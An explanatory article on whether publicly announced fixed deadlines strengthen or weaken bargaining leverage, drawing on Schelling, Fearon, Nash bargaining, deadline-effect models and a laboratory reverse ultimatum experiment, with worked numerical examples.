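# Do publicly announced fixed deadlines help or hurt bargaining leverage?

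## What is a public deadline, and what counts as leverage?

A public deadline is a date when, according to a public announcement by a party to a negotiation or rivalry, something will change. For example, an offer will lapse, a strike will begin, a halt will end, or a product will go on sale. Unions, governments, companies and private buyers announce such dates, usually hoping to get someone else to act. The other side sometimes does act, but it may also note the date and wait.

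### Terms

Leverage here means a party's ability to get a larger share of what a deal is worth, or to change what a rival does. Economists measure shares of the surplus, which is the gain a deal creates over no deal. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house whose owner would sell for as little as £50,000 and whose buyer would pay up to £70,000. They are bargaining over the £20,000 difference, and a price of £65,000 would give the owner three quarters of it.

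A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no deal. Game theorists call this the "disagreement payoff", and teachers of negotiation call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A fallback can also involve continuing to deal with the other side. Sebenius (2016) points out in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that if time is improving your finances and bankrupting the other side, your best alternative to signing today may be to keep talking while refusing to sign.

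A commitment is a step that penalises a party for changing course later, or makes changing course impossible. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) based a theory of bargaining on commitments in *An Essay on Bargaining*, and insisted that they are useless unless the other side can see them. A public statement can serve as a commitment if backing down would bring an audience cost, meaning a penalty imposed on a leader or organisation by its own public, members or investors.

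Threats, promises and forecasts can all include a date, and listeners often cannot tell which they have heard. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat as a pledge to penalize an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward one who goes along. A threat is therefore a burden to its maker when it fails, and a promise when it succeeds. Schelling (1980) uses "threat" more narrowly, for an act the speaker would plainly prefer not to carry out when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is only giving a warning, since he would call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser has reason to wonder whether he means it.

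A forecast commits the speaker to nothing. A builder who says the kitchen will be ready by Easter is usually forecasting, but the customer may well hear a promise. Much of the trouble with announced dates starts with this misunderstanding, because a speaker can miss a forecast with little consequence, but not break a promise.

### Five kinds of announced date

A shared deadline is a date after which no party can make the deal, and one imposed from outside limits everyone's choices at once. Esade's *Tik tok tactics* describes the seller of a Barcelona flat whose buyer had a good mortgage rate that the bank would honour only until the end of the following week. The bank had set that date only for the buyer, but the sale depended on the loan. If the date passed, the buyer would lose the rate and the seller might lose the buyer.

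An ultimatum is a demand with a date for compliance and a stated penalty for refusal. Suppose a landlord writes to a tenant that he will go to court unless the tenant pays the arrears by the 30th. The tenant is under pressure until that date, but once it passes the pressure shifts to the landlord, who must either sue or let the matter slide. If he sues, both of them bear costs, and if he does not, he loses credibility with this tenant and perhaps with his others. The tenant also has to believe that paying will keep the case out of court, which the letter implies but does not say. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, regards this assurance as part of any coercive threat, because without it the target has no choice to make.

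Letting one's own offer lapse is a milder consequence. An employer who holds a job open for a candidate until Friday isn't threatening to harm her, because after Friday she returns to whatever she had before. The deadline limits how long she can compare offers. It also limits the employer, who has in effect reserved the job for her until then and said it won't hire her afterwards. If she doesn't answer by Friday, both lose the chance to make a deal, and whoever has the worse alternative loses more. This is why some employers are still willing to hire the candidate after the deadline.

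A party can also announce dates on which its own restraint will begin and end. For example, a neighbour says he will stop drilling on 1 May, while you sit your exams, and start again on 1 June. He limits only his own choices and asks for nothing. He bears the inconvenience during May, and you lose the quiet when he resumes drilling. An announced pause in AI development has the same structure.

A release date differs again, because the people it affects may not be negotiating with the announcer. For example, a games studio might announce that its new title will go on sale on 10 October. The date constrains the studio a little, since a delay will annoy people, but it mainly affects other people's plans. Customers may put off buying a competing game, and another studio may move its own launch. If the studio misses the date, it loses trust, the customers who held off have waited for nothing,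 and the competitor may be better off.

Announcements often mix these kinds. "We will hold off until June, and then sue unless you have paid" combines an end date with an ultimatum, and a debtor short of cash may focus mainly on the part about June.

### What a date can change: an example with numbers

Suppose a café owner and a baker could earn 100 by running a stall together at a summer fair, and the organisers close registration at noon on Friday. Suppose first that neither could run a stall alone, so each has a fallback of 0 if they don't reach a deal. If they are equally patient and equally willing to take risks, they will probably split the money 50/50.

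Now suppose that the café owner could register a smaller stall by herself and earn 40, while the baker still has nothing. Only 60 of the 100 now depends on their agreeing. They split that 60 equally, she adds her 30 to the 40 she could have had anyway, and the result is 70/30. With fallbacks *a* for her and *b* for him, her share is

*a* + (100 − *a* − *b*) / 2.

The mathematician John Nash reached the same answer in 1950 by a different method. His solution picks the share *x* that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. Here the product is (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*), which peaks at *x* = 70. Real bargainers do not multiply gains, but Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that trading offers and counteroffers leads to an outcome close to Nash's when delay or the risk of a breakdown affects the parties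 only slightly. This result holds only if the modeller has picked the right fallback.

That proviso matters a good deal for deadlines. The 40 counts even though the café owner never takes it. Suppose the talks last until a minute before noon on Friday, and a coin toss decides who makes the final offer. If she makes it, the baker will accept next to nothing, so she keeps almost the whole 100. If he makes it, he has to leave her 40, or she will register alone. Her average is 70.

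Without the closing date, the 40 no longer helps her. She can leave for her small stall at any time, but the baker is already offering her 50 and knows that she won't give that up for 40, so the split stays at 50/50. If a solo stall were worth 60, her threat to leave would be believable and he would have to match it, but she would get about 60, not the 80 that the formula gives. Muthoo states the general principle that an outside offer helps a party only if it beats what they would get without it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this principle in laboratory bargaining in *An outside option experiment* and found that it predicted people's deals well compared with the older practice of treating every outside offer as a fallback.

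So the Friday closing is worth 20 to the café owner only because of what she would have at noon. In Nash's model, as Kibris (2008) notes, two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point are the same problem and have the same solution. A deadline can therefore change the split only by changing something else, and there are three things it can change.

A deadline can change a party's fallback. If the café owner needs a loan for her solo stall and the bank's offer expires on Wednesday, she has no fallback by Friday noon, and the split goes back to 50/50.

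An announcement can also change what the other side believes. Suppose she has no prospect of a solo stall but announces that she will register alone on Thursday. If the baker believes her and thinks she would earn 40, he will settle for 30. If he has seen her accounts, the announcement won't help her.

Finally, a date can change later choices. Suppose the fallbacks are again 0 and 0, and she tells all her regular customers that she will sign with nobody after Wednesday. If breaking her word would cause embarrassment as bad for her as losing 10, there is still 90 to divide on Thursday, and the baker can treat Wednesday as an ordinary day. If it would be as bad as losing more than 100, no later deal is worthwhile for her, and Wednesday really is the end. Even a binding deadline does not necessarily benefit her. The fallbacks are still 0 and 0, so unless she also controls the final offer, they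 reach the same 50/50 split two days sooner.

### Two intuitions

Many people feel that a fixed date shows resolve and forces a decision, and there is a good argument for this. A threat meant to stop someone from starting something needs no date, since the other side triggers it by acting. But when a demand requires someone to act, they can always comply a little later, so, as Schelling put it, "there has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes". Slantchev gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said he was ready to wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over. Slantchev considers this very bad strategy, since the Soviets could have used the wait to make their missiles operational.

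Once a deadline is set, failing to respond by that date counts as a refusal. If the deadline is also public, a party that is bluffing risks embarrassment, so announcing one is some evidence that the party means it. The Program on Negotiation's *Famous Negotiations Cases* describes an American basketball dispute in which the team owners announced that they would cancel the rest of the season unless they had a contract with the players by 7 January 1999. The date had little meaning in itself. The two sides agreed in the early hours of 6 January, on terms that strongly favoured the owners. One case cannot separate the effect of the date from the other pressures on the players by then, but it is the kind of case people have in mind when they say that deadlines create leverage. Mediators in territorial conflicts similarly assume that fixed time limits favour pragmatism, though Pinfari (2010),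 in *Time to agree*, observes that they typically pay little attention to whether the resulting agreements last.

The opposite intuition is that an opponent who knows the date knows how long to hold out. This reasoning is also sound as far as it goes. Suppose a boycott costs a shop 2 a week, and giving in to the organisers would cost it 30. If they announce that the boycott will end after ten weeks, the owner can expect to lose 20 and wait it out. If they name no end, the owner has to consider that it may run past the fifteenth week, by which time giving in at the start would have been cheaper. Conventional wisdom applies the same reasoning to a negotiator's own time limit. It holds that negotiators should hide the limit, especially when their position is weak, because the other side will otherwise stall until they are desperate. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*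 questions this advice on experimental grounds.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of dates. The basketball players faced a date after which their position would get worse, while the shop owner faces one after which things get better. Timing also matters for both kinds. Schelling noted that a target cannot comply if it has too little time and has no need to if it has too much.

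### Four things to ask

One can start assessing any announced deadline by asking which party delay would hurt more, since this is often not the party that set the date. A union with a large strike fund can wait a month more easily than a firm with an empty warehouse, whichever of them announced the one-month deadline.

Deadlines also differ in what happens when they expire. A season may end, an offer may lapse, or a neighbour may start drilling again. Sometimes nothing happens, and such a deadline can work only while people believe that something will.

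It also matters how much moving the date would hurt, and whom. Abramson, in *Time-Pressured Negotiations*, writes that the most common false deadline is one that the parties can extend, and advises negotiators to test a date before they rush to meet it. A buyer may agree to keep an offer open if the seller can show that the extra time serves them both, and a judge may postpone a trial if both sides ask. Likewise, in Muthoo's account, public commitments add to the announcer's bargaining power only if backing down would do the announcer enough harm.

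Finally, a public deadline gives others time to prepare. Muthoo mentions that Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before it took on the miners' union, so that a strike would hurt less. The government had to guess when it would need the coal, but an opponent who knows the deadline can plan the stockpile to the week.

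## How can binding yourself in public win a better deal?

An opponent can use a public deadline to plan a stockpile to the week, so a party needs a good reason to announce one. The best-known reason comes from Schelling, who argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he thought of the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His 1956 essay on the subject became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

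### Giving up the freedom to concede

Schelling starts with two people who could settle at any of several prices. Each would accept less than he is asking for rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. So neither has much reason to believe the other when he says he has reached his limit.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who says he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the buyer shows the seller the bet, and the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, the seller will accept that price.

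Like any commitment, the bet works only if the other side can see it. It also has to be hard to undo. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing. The buyer can guard against this by betting with so many people that the seller can't bring them all into the talks.

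The buyer also has to commit first. Schelling imagined a society where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. Whoever says them first names the price, and the other can only accept or refuse. If the two are bargaining by letter, though, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. A bargainer who can't receive letters has an advantage if the other side knows this, because nobody can deter him by committing first.

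The buyer also risks misjudging what the seller will accept. If the seller would rather keep the house than take less than $17,000, the buyer loses a purchase that could have left him $3,000 better off.

Few people make such bets, but many stake their reputations. Schelling's example is a union that wants $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that the firm can afford $2, and even that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. Management can then see that the officials might lose their jobs if they accept less. This works only if the members know both what the officials demanded and what they got, so an opponent with no constituency of its own may try to move the talks into private.

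Schelling wrote during the Cold War, when, according to Fontaine, policy discussion centred on how the United States could show its commitment to the "free world". Reiter lists some of the methods that Schelling and others described, including binding alliance treaties and small deployments of troops. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) objects that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that he used as examples, and that his approach substitutes technique for political insight. This gives reason to doubt how often governments bargain this way, but the calculation in the house buyer example is still correct.

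### Audience costs

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, applied the idea behind the buyer's bet to political leaders. In his model, two states dispute a prize, and at every moment each can attack, back down or let the crisis continue. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation has lasted.

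Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, works through a simplified case in which each side knows everything about the other. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each country and each would lose 60 in a war. The penalty for backing down grows by 10 a week for the first country, which has a free press, and by 5 a week for the second. After six weeks, the first country's leader would lose more by backing down than by fighting. The second country's leader would not reach that point until week twelve. He knows that if he waits six weeks, his opponent will prefer war to retreat and his own penalty for backing down will have grown. So he gives in on the first day, and the first country wins without losing anything.

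In Fearon's model, neither side knows how costly the other would find a war, and each learns about this from how long the other stays in the crisis. He concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Once the crisis has begun, public information about the two sides' military strength has no direct effect on who backs down.

That conclusion depends on publics penalising leaders who retreat, and political scientists dispute whether they do. Fearon's mechanism also differs a little from Schelling's, in which the house buyer changes his own incentives and the seller already knows everything else. Fearon's leader also gives evidence about what he wanted all along, because a leader who expected to back down would be reluctant to increase the penalty for doing so.

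*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two ways for a leader to give such evidence. Leaders can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which they incur only if they fail to follow through. Or they can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. A union ties its hands when its president promises the members a strike on 1 March, and sinks costs when it hires buses and prints placards.

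Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands with public threats, even though this creates a greater risk of war. They lose nothing if a threat works, whereas they have to pay for mobilising whether or not the other side gives in. But if the other side resists, a leader who has made a public threat has more to lose by retreating.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledged that real leaders sometimes seem to. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) offers a possible explanation. Mobilisation sinks costs, but it also ties hands, because it improves the chance of winning a war and so makes fighting more attractive. In Slantchev's model, which includes both effects, some leaders do bluff. A strike fund also has both effects, because the union pays to build it up and can then endure a strike more easily.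 An employer who sees a full fund and a public strike date therefore has better evidence that the union will strike than the date alone would give, but doesn't have proof.

### Public demands in a divisible bargain

In Fearon's model, states compete for a prize that goes entirely to one of them, but most bargains can end in a split. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, each gets 0 if they don't agree, and B makes the final offer. Without any commitments, B offers next to nothing and A accepts.

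Now suppose A has publicly demanded 70. A's public will impose a penalty *c* if A signs for less, but none if A gets at least 70 or walks away. An offer *x* below 70 leaves A with *x* − *c*, so A will accept it only if *x* is at least *c*. B must therefore offer the smaller of 70 and *c*. If *c* is 60, B offers 60. Without the public demand, B would have offered almost nothing.

A gets 60 but owes a penalty of 60 for signing for less than 70. If the same person collects the money and pays the penalty, she is no better off than if she had kept quiet. In a union, however, the members would collect the higher wage, while the president might lose her job. If A had demanded 60 in the first place, B would have made the same offer and A would have owed no penalty. A negotiator should therefore demand no more than the penalty can induce the other side to offer.

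The example also assumes that A's public would forgive a failure to reach any deal. If the public would be equally angry about that, A would face the same penalty whether it accepted a low offer or refused it. The penalty would then not affect A's choice, and B could go back to offering almost nothing. A's leverage therefore depends on how much more harshly its public would treat a concession than a breakdown.

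In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar (2005) model talks in which both sides can bind themselves in public. Each negotiator chooses a public demand before the two exchange offers, and one who signs for less than that demand suffers politically at home. They found that a public demand brings leverage when breaking it is politically damaging. But when the two negotiators would suffer fairly similar damage, both make demands so high that no agreement can satisfy them both, and both end up worse off than if neither had made a public demand.

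They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by making a certain choice, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither made it. In a simple version, two sides divide 100. Each either demands 60 or stays silent, and a side that gets less than it demanded loses half the shortfall, so one that demanded 60 and got 50 would lose 5. Suppose they settle by Nash's rule, which picks the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains. If only A has demanded 60, a 60/40 split gives 60 × 40 = 2,400, while an even split gives only 45 × 50 = 2,250 after A's penalty, so A gets its 60. If both have demanded 60, they split evenly and each loses 5.

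| What each side keeps after penalties (A, B) | B stays silent | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | 45, 45 |

If B is silent, A does better by making its demand, because it keeps 60 instead of 50. If B makes its demand, A still does better by making its own, because it keeps 45 instead of 40. The same is true for B. So both make demands, and each keeps 5 less than if both had stayed silent.

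Larger penalties do more damage. Suppose two sides are dividing 100, both have demanded 70, and each would pay a fixed penalty of 60 for accepting less. Neither would accept a share below 60, because the penalty would exceed it. No split gives both sides that much, so the talks fail and the whole 100 is lost. If the penalties are 40, they can still agree on any split between 40/60 and 60/40, but both will have accepted less than they demanded and must pay the penalty. An even split would leave each with 10 after the penalty.

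With these fixed penalties, a side that learned of the other's demand in time would do better to stay silent. Nash's rule would then leave it 30, which is more than 10 or nothing. So who speaks first matters a great deal here, and the worst outcomes come when both sides speak at once, as with the crossed letters in Schelling's example.

Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009) extended the analysis to international crises in *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*. They assumed that each side knows how the other would fare in a war, so neither learns anything from a threat. They found that public commitments still bring leverage, and that war can follow when both sides use them. Suppose a war would destroy 40 of the 100 and leave each side with 30. If both have publicly demanded 70, and would lose 25 for accepting less, each needs at least 55 to prefer a settlement to fighting. Together they need 110,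 so they fight, although both would have done better with an even split without the public demands. Penalties above 20 are enough to rule out every deal in this example, whereas they would have to exceed 50 if each side's fallback were 0.

These results give a reason to negotiate in secret. Outsiders who don't know what a negotiator first asked for can't penalise her for accepting less. Schelling also observed that two parties who both fear a stalemate may agree to keep their talks secret.

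### Commitments that may not hold

So far we have assumed that each side knows how much damage backing down would do, which is rarely the case. A minister who promises to reject a treaty may find next month that the newspapers have lost interest, or that her party is holding her to the promise.

In Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), bargainers decide whether to attempt a commitment before they know how much they would lose by abandoning it. Each hopes that its own commitment will hold and the other's will not. Sometimes both hold, and the talks fail even though both parties are rational and would have preferred some possible deals to no deal.

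Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) took the idea further in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. Suppose each side can try to commit itself to taking nearly all of the 100, and each attempt has an even chance of holding. If only one holds, that side gets everything. If neither holds, they split the money equally, and if both hold, they get nothing. Each side does better by trying, whatever the other does. Trying raises its average payoff from 50 to 75 if the other side refrains, and from 25 to 37.5 if the other side also tries. So both try, even though each would average more if neither did, and a quarter of the negotiations end in conflict.

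More reliable commitments make this worse. If each attempt holds nine times in ten, both will hold 81% of the time, and each side can expect less than 10. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that the result changes if commitments never fail and cost a little to make. A side that is sure the other has claimed everything gains nothing by making its own claim, so it may avoid the cost and give in. A slight chance that the other side's commitment will collapse removes that reason to hold back.

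If the announcer of a public deadline might be able to back out, the other side is encouraged to make a stand too. This is a reason to doubt that having a way out makes a public deadline safe.

### Imitating the stubborn

A bargainer without a bet or an angry public can still try to look like someone who never gives in. Game theorists use the term "obstinate type" for a bargainer who insists on a particular share and refuses anything less. Özyurt credits the first definition to Roger Myerson, and Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000) built an influential theory on it in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Even if obstinate types are uncommon, an ordinary bargainer can gain by imitating one. Each side then waits, hoping the other is only pretending, and over time becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn. Delay hurts the more impatient side more, which puts it at a disadvantage.

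Özyurt added obstinate leaders to Fearon's crisis and found that a strong domestic audience can become a handicap. In the example of the same two countries, the prize is still 100 and the penalties still grow by 10 and 5 a week, but each leader now has an even chance of being obstinate. Another week of waiting adds 10 to the first leader's penalty for backing down, so he will wait only if there is roughly a one in ten chance that the second leader will give in that week and leave him the prize. The second leader's penalty grows half as fast, so he needs only about a one in twenty chance that the first will give in.

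The second leader is therefore more likely to give in during any given week, and holding out is stronger evidence of obstinacy in his case. An ordinary leader in his place would certainly have given in within ten weeks, so if he lasts that long, everyone can conclude that he is obstinate. The first leader would need twenty weeks to build the same reputation.

Which leader benefits depends on the cost of war. If war would cost each country 60, then by week six the first leader will prefer fighting to backing down. The second leader's reputation will not yet be complete, so the first leader has the advantage, as in Fearon's model. If war would cost each country 150, the first leader would not reach that point until week fifteen. The second leader's reputation would already be complete by then, so if the first leader is only pretending, he has an even chance of giving in at the start.

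In general, the country with the faster-growing penalty has the advantage only if the value of the prize divided by the cost of war exceeds the odds that a leader is obstinate. Özyurt adds that a penalty that starts higher than the other side's and grows at the same speed always helps. The risk comes from penalties that grow quickly while a party waits.

A bargainer may be able to avoid the wait by threatening to leave. Özyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, studies bargainers who threaten both to make no further concessions and to walk out unless the other side agrees. Again, ordinary negotiators can make these threats believable by imitating obstinate ones. When one bargainer can set a deadline this way, the model predicts a single, efficient deal and a shift in bargaining power towards that bargainer. This is the most direct theoretical support for announcing one's own deadline,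 but it depends on the other side thinking that the announcer might be obstinate enough to leave. In Jack Fanning's related model, the deadline binds both sides.

### What a date adds to a demand

Setting a public deadline makes it easier to see whether a negotiator has kept her word. A union president who has sworn to get $2 can repeat that demand for months while management offers $1.60, and nobody can accuse her of backing down until she signs. Management may be happy to wait. But if she has promised a strike at six in the morning on 1 March, anyone can go to the factory gates at seven and see whether it has begun.

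Schelling thought this kind of visibility essential. If a threat leaves room for judgement, the other side will expect the threatener to use it to back down, because when the time comes both will want to avoid the damage. His example was the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 its administrators said they would give more money to countries with especially sound policies and less to the others. But they had not decided how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country's aid had been raised or cut, and the threat was not very plausible. A cut of a stated amount on a stated day would have been easy to check.

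A deadline can also make a commitment harder to undo by leaving too little time to change it. Schelling mentions American officials negotiating under a law that limits what they can concede. Their position is firm if Congress clearly will not meet again to change the law before the talks have to end. Similarly, someone can send a final offer with a messenger who will be too far away to receive new instructions in time. Without a time limit, the other side could wait for Congress to return or for the messenger to write home.

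But a date commits the announcer only to what she said would happen on it. The union president who promised a strike on 1 March has kept her promise once the members walk out. If she settles for $1.60 on 2 March, she has not broken it, although the members may object to the amount. To hold out for $2, she needs a separate commitment to that figure, and management needs to believe both commitments. If management thinks she will strike for a day and then accept $1.60, it has to weigh only the cost of a one-day strike.

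A precise deadline also makes it harder for the announcer to back down. Schelling noted that a bargainer who wants to concede needs an excuse, preferably one that lets him claim he has kept to his original position. His opponent may even help him find it. A union with vague demands can accept a smaller rise and point to better pensions, but it is harder to explain why it let a deadline of six o'clock on 1 March pass. A precise date makes the other side take the deadline seriously, but it can also trap both sides in a strike that neither wants.

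Schelling suggested that a threatener can reduce this risk by dividing one large threat into several small ones. A recipient government may not believe a donor's threat to end all aid, because ending it would hurt both governments. By cutting aid a little after each misuse of funds, the donor can show early that it will carry out its threats. A union could likewise announce one-day strikes on four successive Fridays. The first would cost members a day's pay, which would give management some evidence that the union would go through with the other three.

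## Who gains as a shared deadline approaches?

A shared deadline rules out any later deal, whoever chose the date, and both sides know this in advance. By contrast, a union that announces a strike for 1 March can still sign a contract on 2 March.

### Working back from the last offer

In 1972 the economist Ingolf Ståhl analysed a game in which two bargainers take turns making offers until a final round. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011) note in *Optimal deadlines for agreements* that the deadline affects these offers even though the players never reach it.

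Suppose A and B have three rounds to divide some money. Delay costs them business, so they have 100 to divide in the first round, 90 in the second and 80 in the third. A makes the offers in rounds one and three, and B in round two. If they still disagree after round three, both get 0.

The game can be solved by backward induction, working out the last move first. In round three B would accept almost nothing, because refusing would leave him with 0, so A would keep 80. In round two B would therefore have to offer A 80, leaving himself 10 of the 90. So in round one A needs to offer B only 10, and they agree at once, with A keeping 90.

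Now suppose B has a fallback of 40 after the deadline. In round three, A would have to offer him 40 and keep 40. In round two, B would offer A 40 and keep 50. So in round one, A has to offer B 50, and they split the money equally.

| What each would get (A, B) | Round 3: 80 left | Round 2: 90 left | Round 1: 100 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fallbacks are 0 | 80, 0 | 80, 10 | 90, 10 |
| B's fallback is 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 50, 50 |

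Both rows have the same deadline, but B's fallback of 40 moves 40 from A to B. Giving A that fallback instead would change nothing, because she already expects 80 in round three.

The right to make the last offer matters even more in this example. If both fallbacks are 0 and the deadline falls after round two, B makes the final offer and A gets only 10 of the 100. B would gain 80 by moving the deadline one round earlier. A deadline can be very valuable to a bargainer, but only because it determines who makes the last offer and what happens if the other side refuses it.

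The last offer is worth less when delay has used up most of the money. Suppose the sum keeps falling by 10 a round and the deadline comes after round nine, when only 20 is left. A again makes the last offer, but by the same reasoning she now gets 60 in round one instead of 90.

### Why deals wait for the deadline

Bargainers in Ståhl's model settle immediately, but real bargainers often take longer. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial. Economists call this clustering the deadline effect and have several explanations for it.

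One reason deals cluster at the deadline is that the two sides don't know enough about each other. In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information*, William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2013) study a seller who doesn't know how much the buyer values the goods. The seller would like to hold out for a high price, but the buyer knows she will be tempted to lower it later. Some deals happen gradually as the price falls, and then a burst of deals comes at the deadline, when no lower offer can follow.

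The burst of last-minute agreements is larger when bargainers have worse alternatives to a deal. Suppose the seller's final price is 60 and the goods are worth 70 to the buyer. If the buyer has no alternative, he will accept and gain 10, but if he could gain 20 by buying elsewhere, he will refuse.

Another explanation is that rejecting an offer can make it harder to accept a worse one later. If a union has turned down a 4% rise, its members may not forgive it for accepting 3% a month later. Fershtman and Seidmann (1993), in *Deadline effects and inefficient delay in bargaining with endogenous commitment*, assume that anyone who rejects an offer can never accept a worse one afterwards, and find that sufficiently patient bargainers then wait until the deadline.

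Suppose A and B can divide 100 today or 90 tomorrow, which is the deadline, and a coin toss will decide who makes tomorrow's offer. If A offers B 60 today and he refuses, he will get at least 60 tomorrow, because he can no longer accept less. If he wins the toss, he will keep all 90, so refusing is worth 75 to him on average. B also gains on average by refusing any other offer below 90, so A would have to give him 90 to settle today, leaving herself only 10. If she makes no offer, she can expect an average of 45 tomorrow, so they wait and lose 10 between them. In this example, they would settle today only if waiting would destroy more than a third of the money.

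Here the ability to commit helps neither side, unlike in Schelling's example of the house buyer. Each side avoids making a serious offer because doing so would strengthen the other's position.

Bargainers may also wait because they are too optimistic. If A and B each think they have an 80% chance of making the final offer, each expects about 80 of the 100, and no split today can satisfy both. Damiano and colleagues describe a model by Muhamet Yildiz (2004) in which such optimism delays agreement until close to the deadline. The effect disappears if the two sides are uncertain when the deadline will arrive.

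Uncertainty about a deadline's date is common. Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2007) point out that negotiators may know that a government can impose a deadline at any time. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016), uncertainty about the date drives the deadline effect. Jack Fanning was a doctoral student in the summer of 2011, when Congress raised the limit on US government borrowing just in time to prevent a default. According to Brown University's profile, *Jack Fanning*, the standoff had a major impact on him.

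In Fanning's model, ordinary bargainers imitate obstinate types, who never lower their demands. Suppose A and B each demand 60 of the 100 and both have fallbacks of 0. Whoever gives in gets 40. If A holds out for another hour, A gains 20 if B gives in and loses 40 if the deadline arrives first. Ignoring losses from delay itself, holding out is worthwhile only if B is at least twice as likely to give in as the deadline is to arrive. If the deadline has a 1% chance of arriving in that hour, a 2% chance that B will give in is enough, but if it has a 10% chance, A needs a 20% chance. Concessions therefore become more frequent as the deadline becomes more likely to arrive, but some pairs wait too long and get nothing.

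Fanning also worked out how bargainers split the surplus when obstinate types are very rare. If those types only make fixed demands, the split approaches Nash's solution, however impatient either side is. With fallbacks of 40 for B and 0 for A, B would get 70, as the café owner did in the earlier example. A would get less than B because A has no fallback. If obstinate types can follow more complicated plans, the split instead approaches the result of an alternating-offers game with the same deadline and no obstinate types.

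A precisely known deadline can have similar effects if the parties can't be sure how long it will take to complete a deal. In his *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"* (2016), Fanning gives the example of sports teams that agree on a player's transfer before midnight but may not finish the paperwork in time. Ma and Manove's *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (1993) studies bargainers whose offers take an unpredictable time to arrive. In its model, the two sides delay at first, then make and reject offers, and usually agree late, though they sometimes miss the deadline.

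These models are a reason for caution in crediting a deadline with the deals made just before it. In Fershtman and Seidmann's model, the parties settle at the deadline because its approach gave them a reason to wait.

### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters can change a deadline while keeping everything else the same. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988) found that many laboratory bargainers reached agreement only near the deadline. According to Gneezy and colleagues, this clustering persisted under different conditions much more reliably than other features of the bargaining outcomes.

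That result concerns when people settle. To find out who gains, Gneezy and colleagues invented the "reverse ultimatum game". In an ordinary ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. In the reverse version, the proposer can try again after a rejection but has to raise the offer each time. The proposer can also end the game, leaving both with nothing.

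The players divided 25 tokens. If there is no deadline and both players care only about money, the responder should keep refusing until the offer reaches 24, because the proposer would always rather raise it than get nothing. With a deadline, the proposer should instead keep 24, because they can wait until the last second, when there is no time for another offer.

Gneezy and colleagues recruited 96 people in the Boston area, mostly students, who each played 25 games with changing partners. Some had no deadline, some had three minutes and some had one minute. The first two rows below are the experiment's results, and the averages in the last two are calculated from them, counting each failed game as zero.

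| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's average tokens when the pair agreed | 13.34 | 11.48 | 10.52 |
| Games that ended without a deal | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| Proposer's average tokens over all games | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Responder's average tokens over all games | 11.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The deadline helped the proposers, but much less than the theory predicts, and it led to more failed negotiations. With the one-minute limit, responders earned about 3.4 fewer tokens per game than with no deadline and proposers earned only 1.1 more, a combined loss of about 2.3 tokens.

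Proposers clearly waited for the deadline. With no deadline, 42% of agreements came in the first 40 seconds. With the three-minute limit, 76% came in the last 20 seconds, and the average final proposal came a minute later than without a limit. Responders usually accepted within a few seconds of that proposal, which suggests that proposers caused the delay.

Ideas of fairness probably limited their advantage. Even with no deadline, when a responder refused 13 tokens, the proposer ended the game about a fifth of the time, although raising the offer to 14 would have left the proposer with 11. The pot was worth only $1.25, so rejecting a split that seemed unfair cost little. People with more at stake might behave differently.

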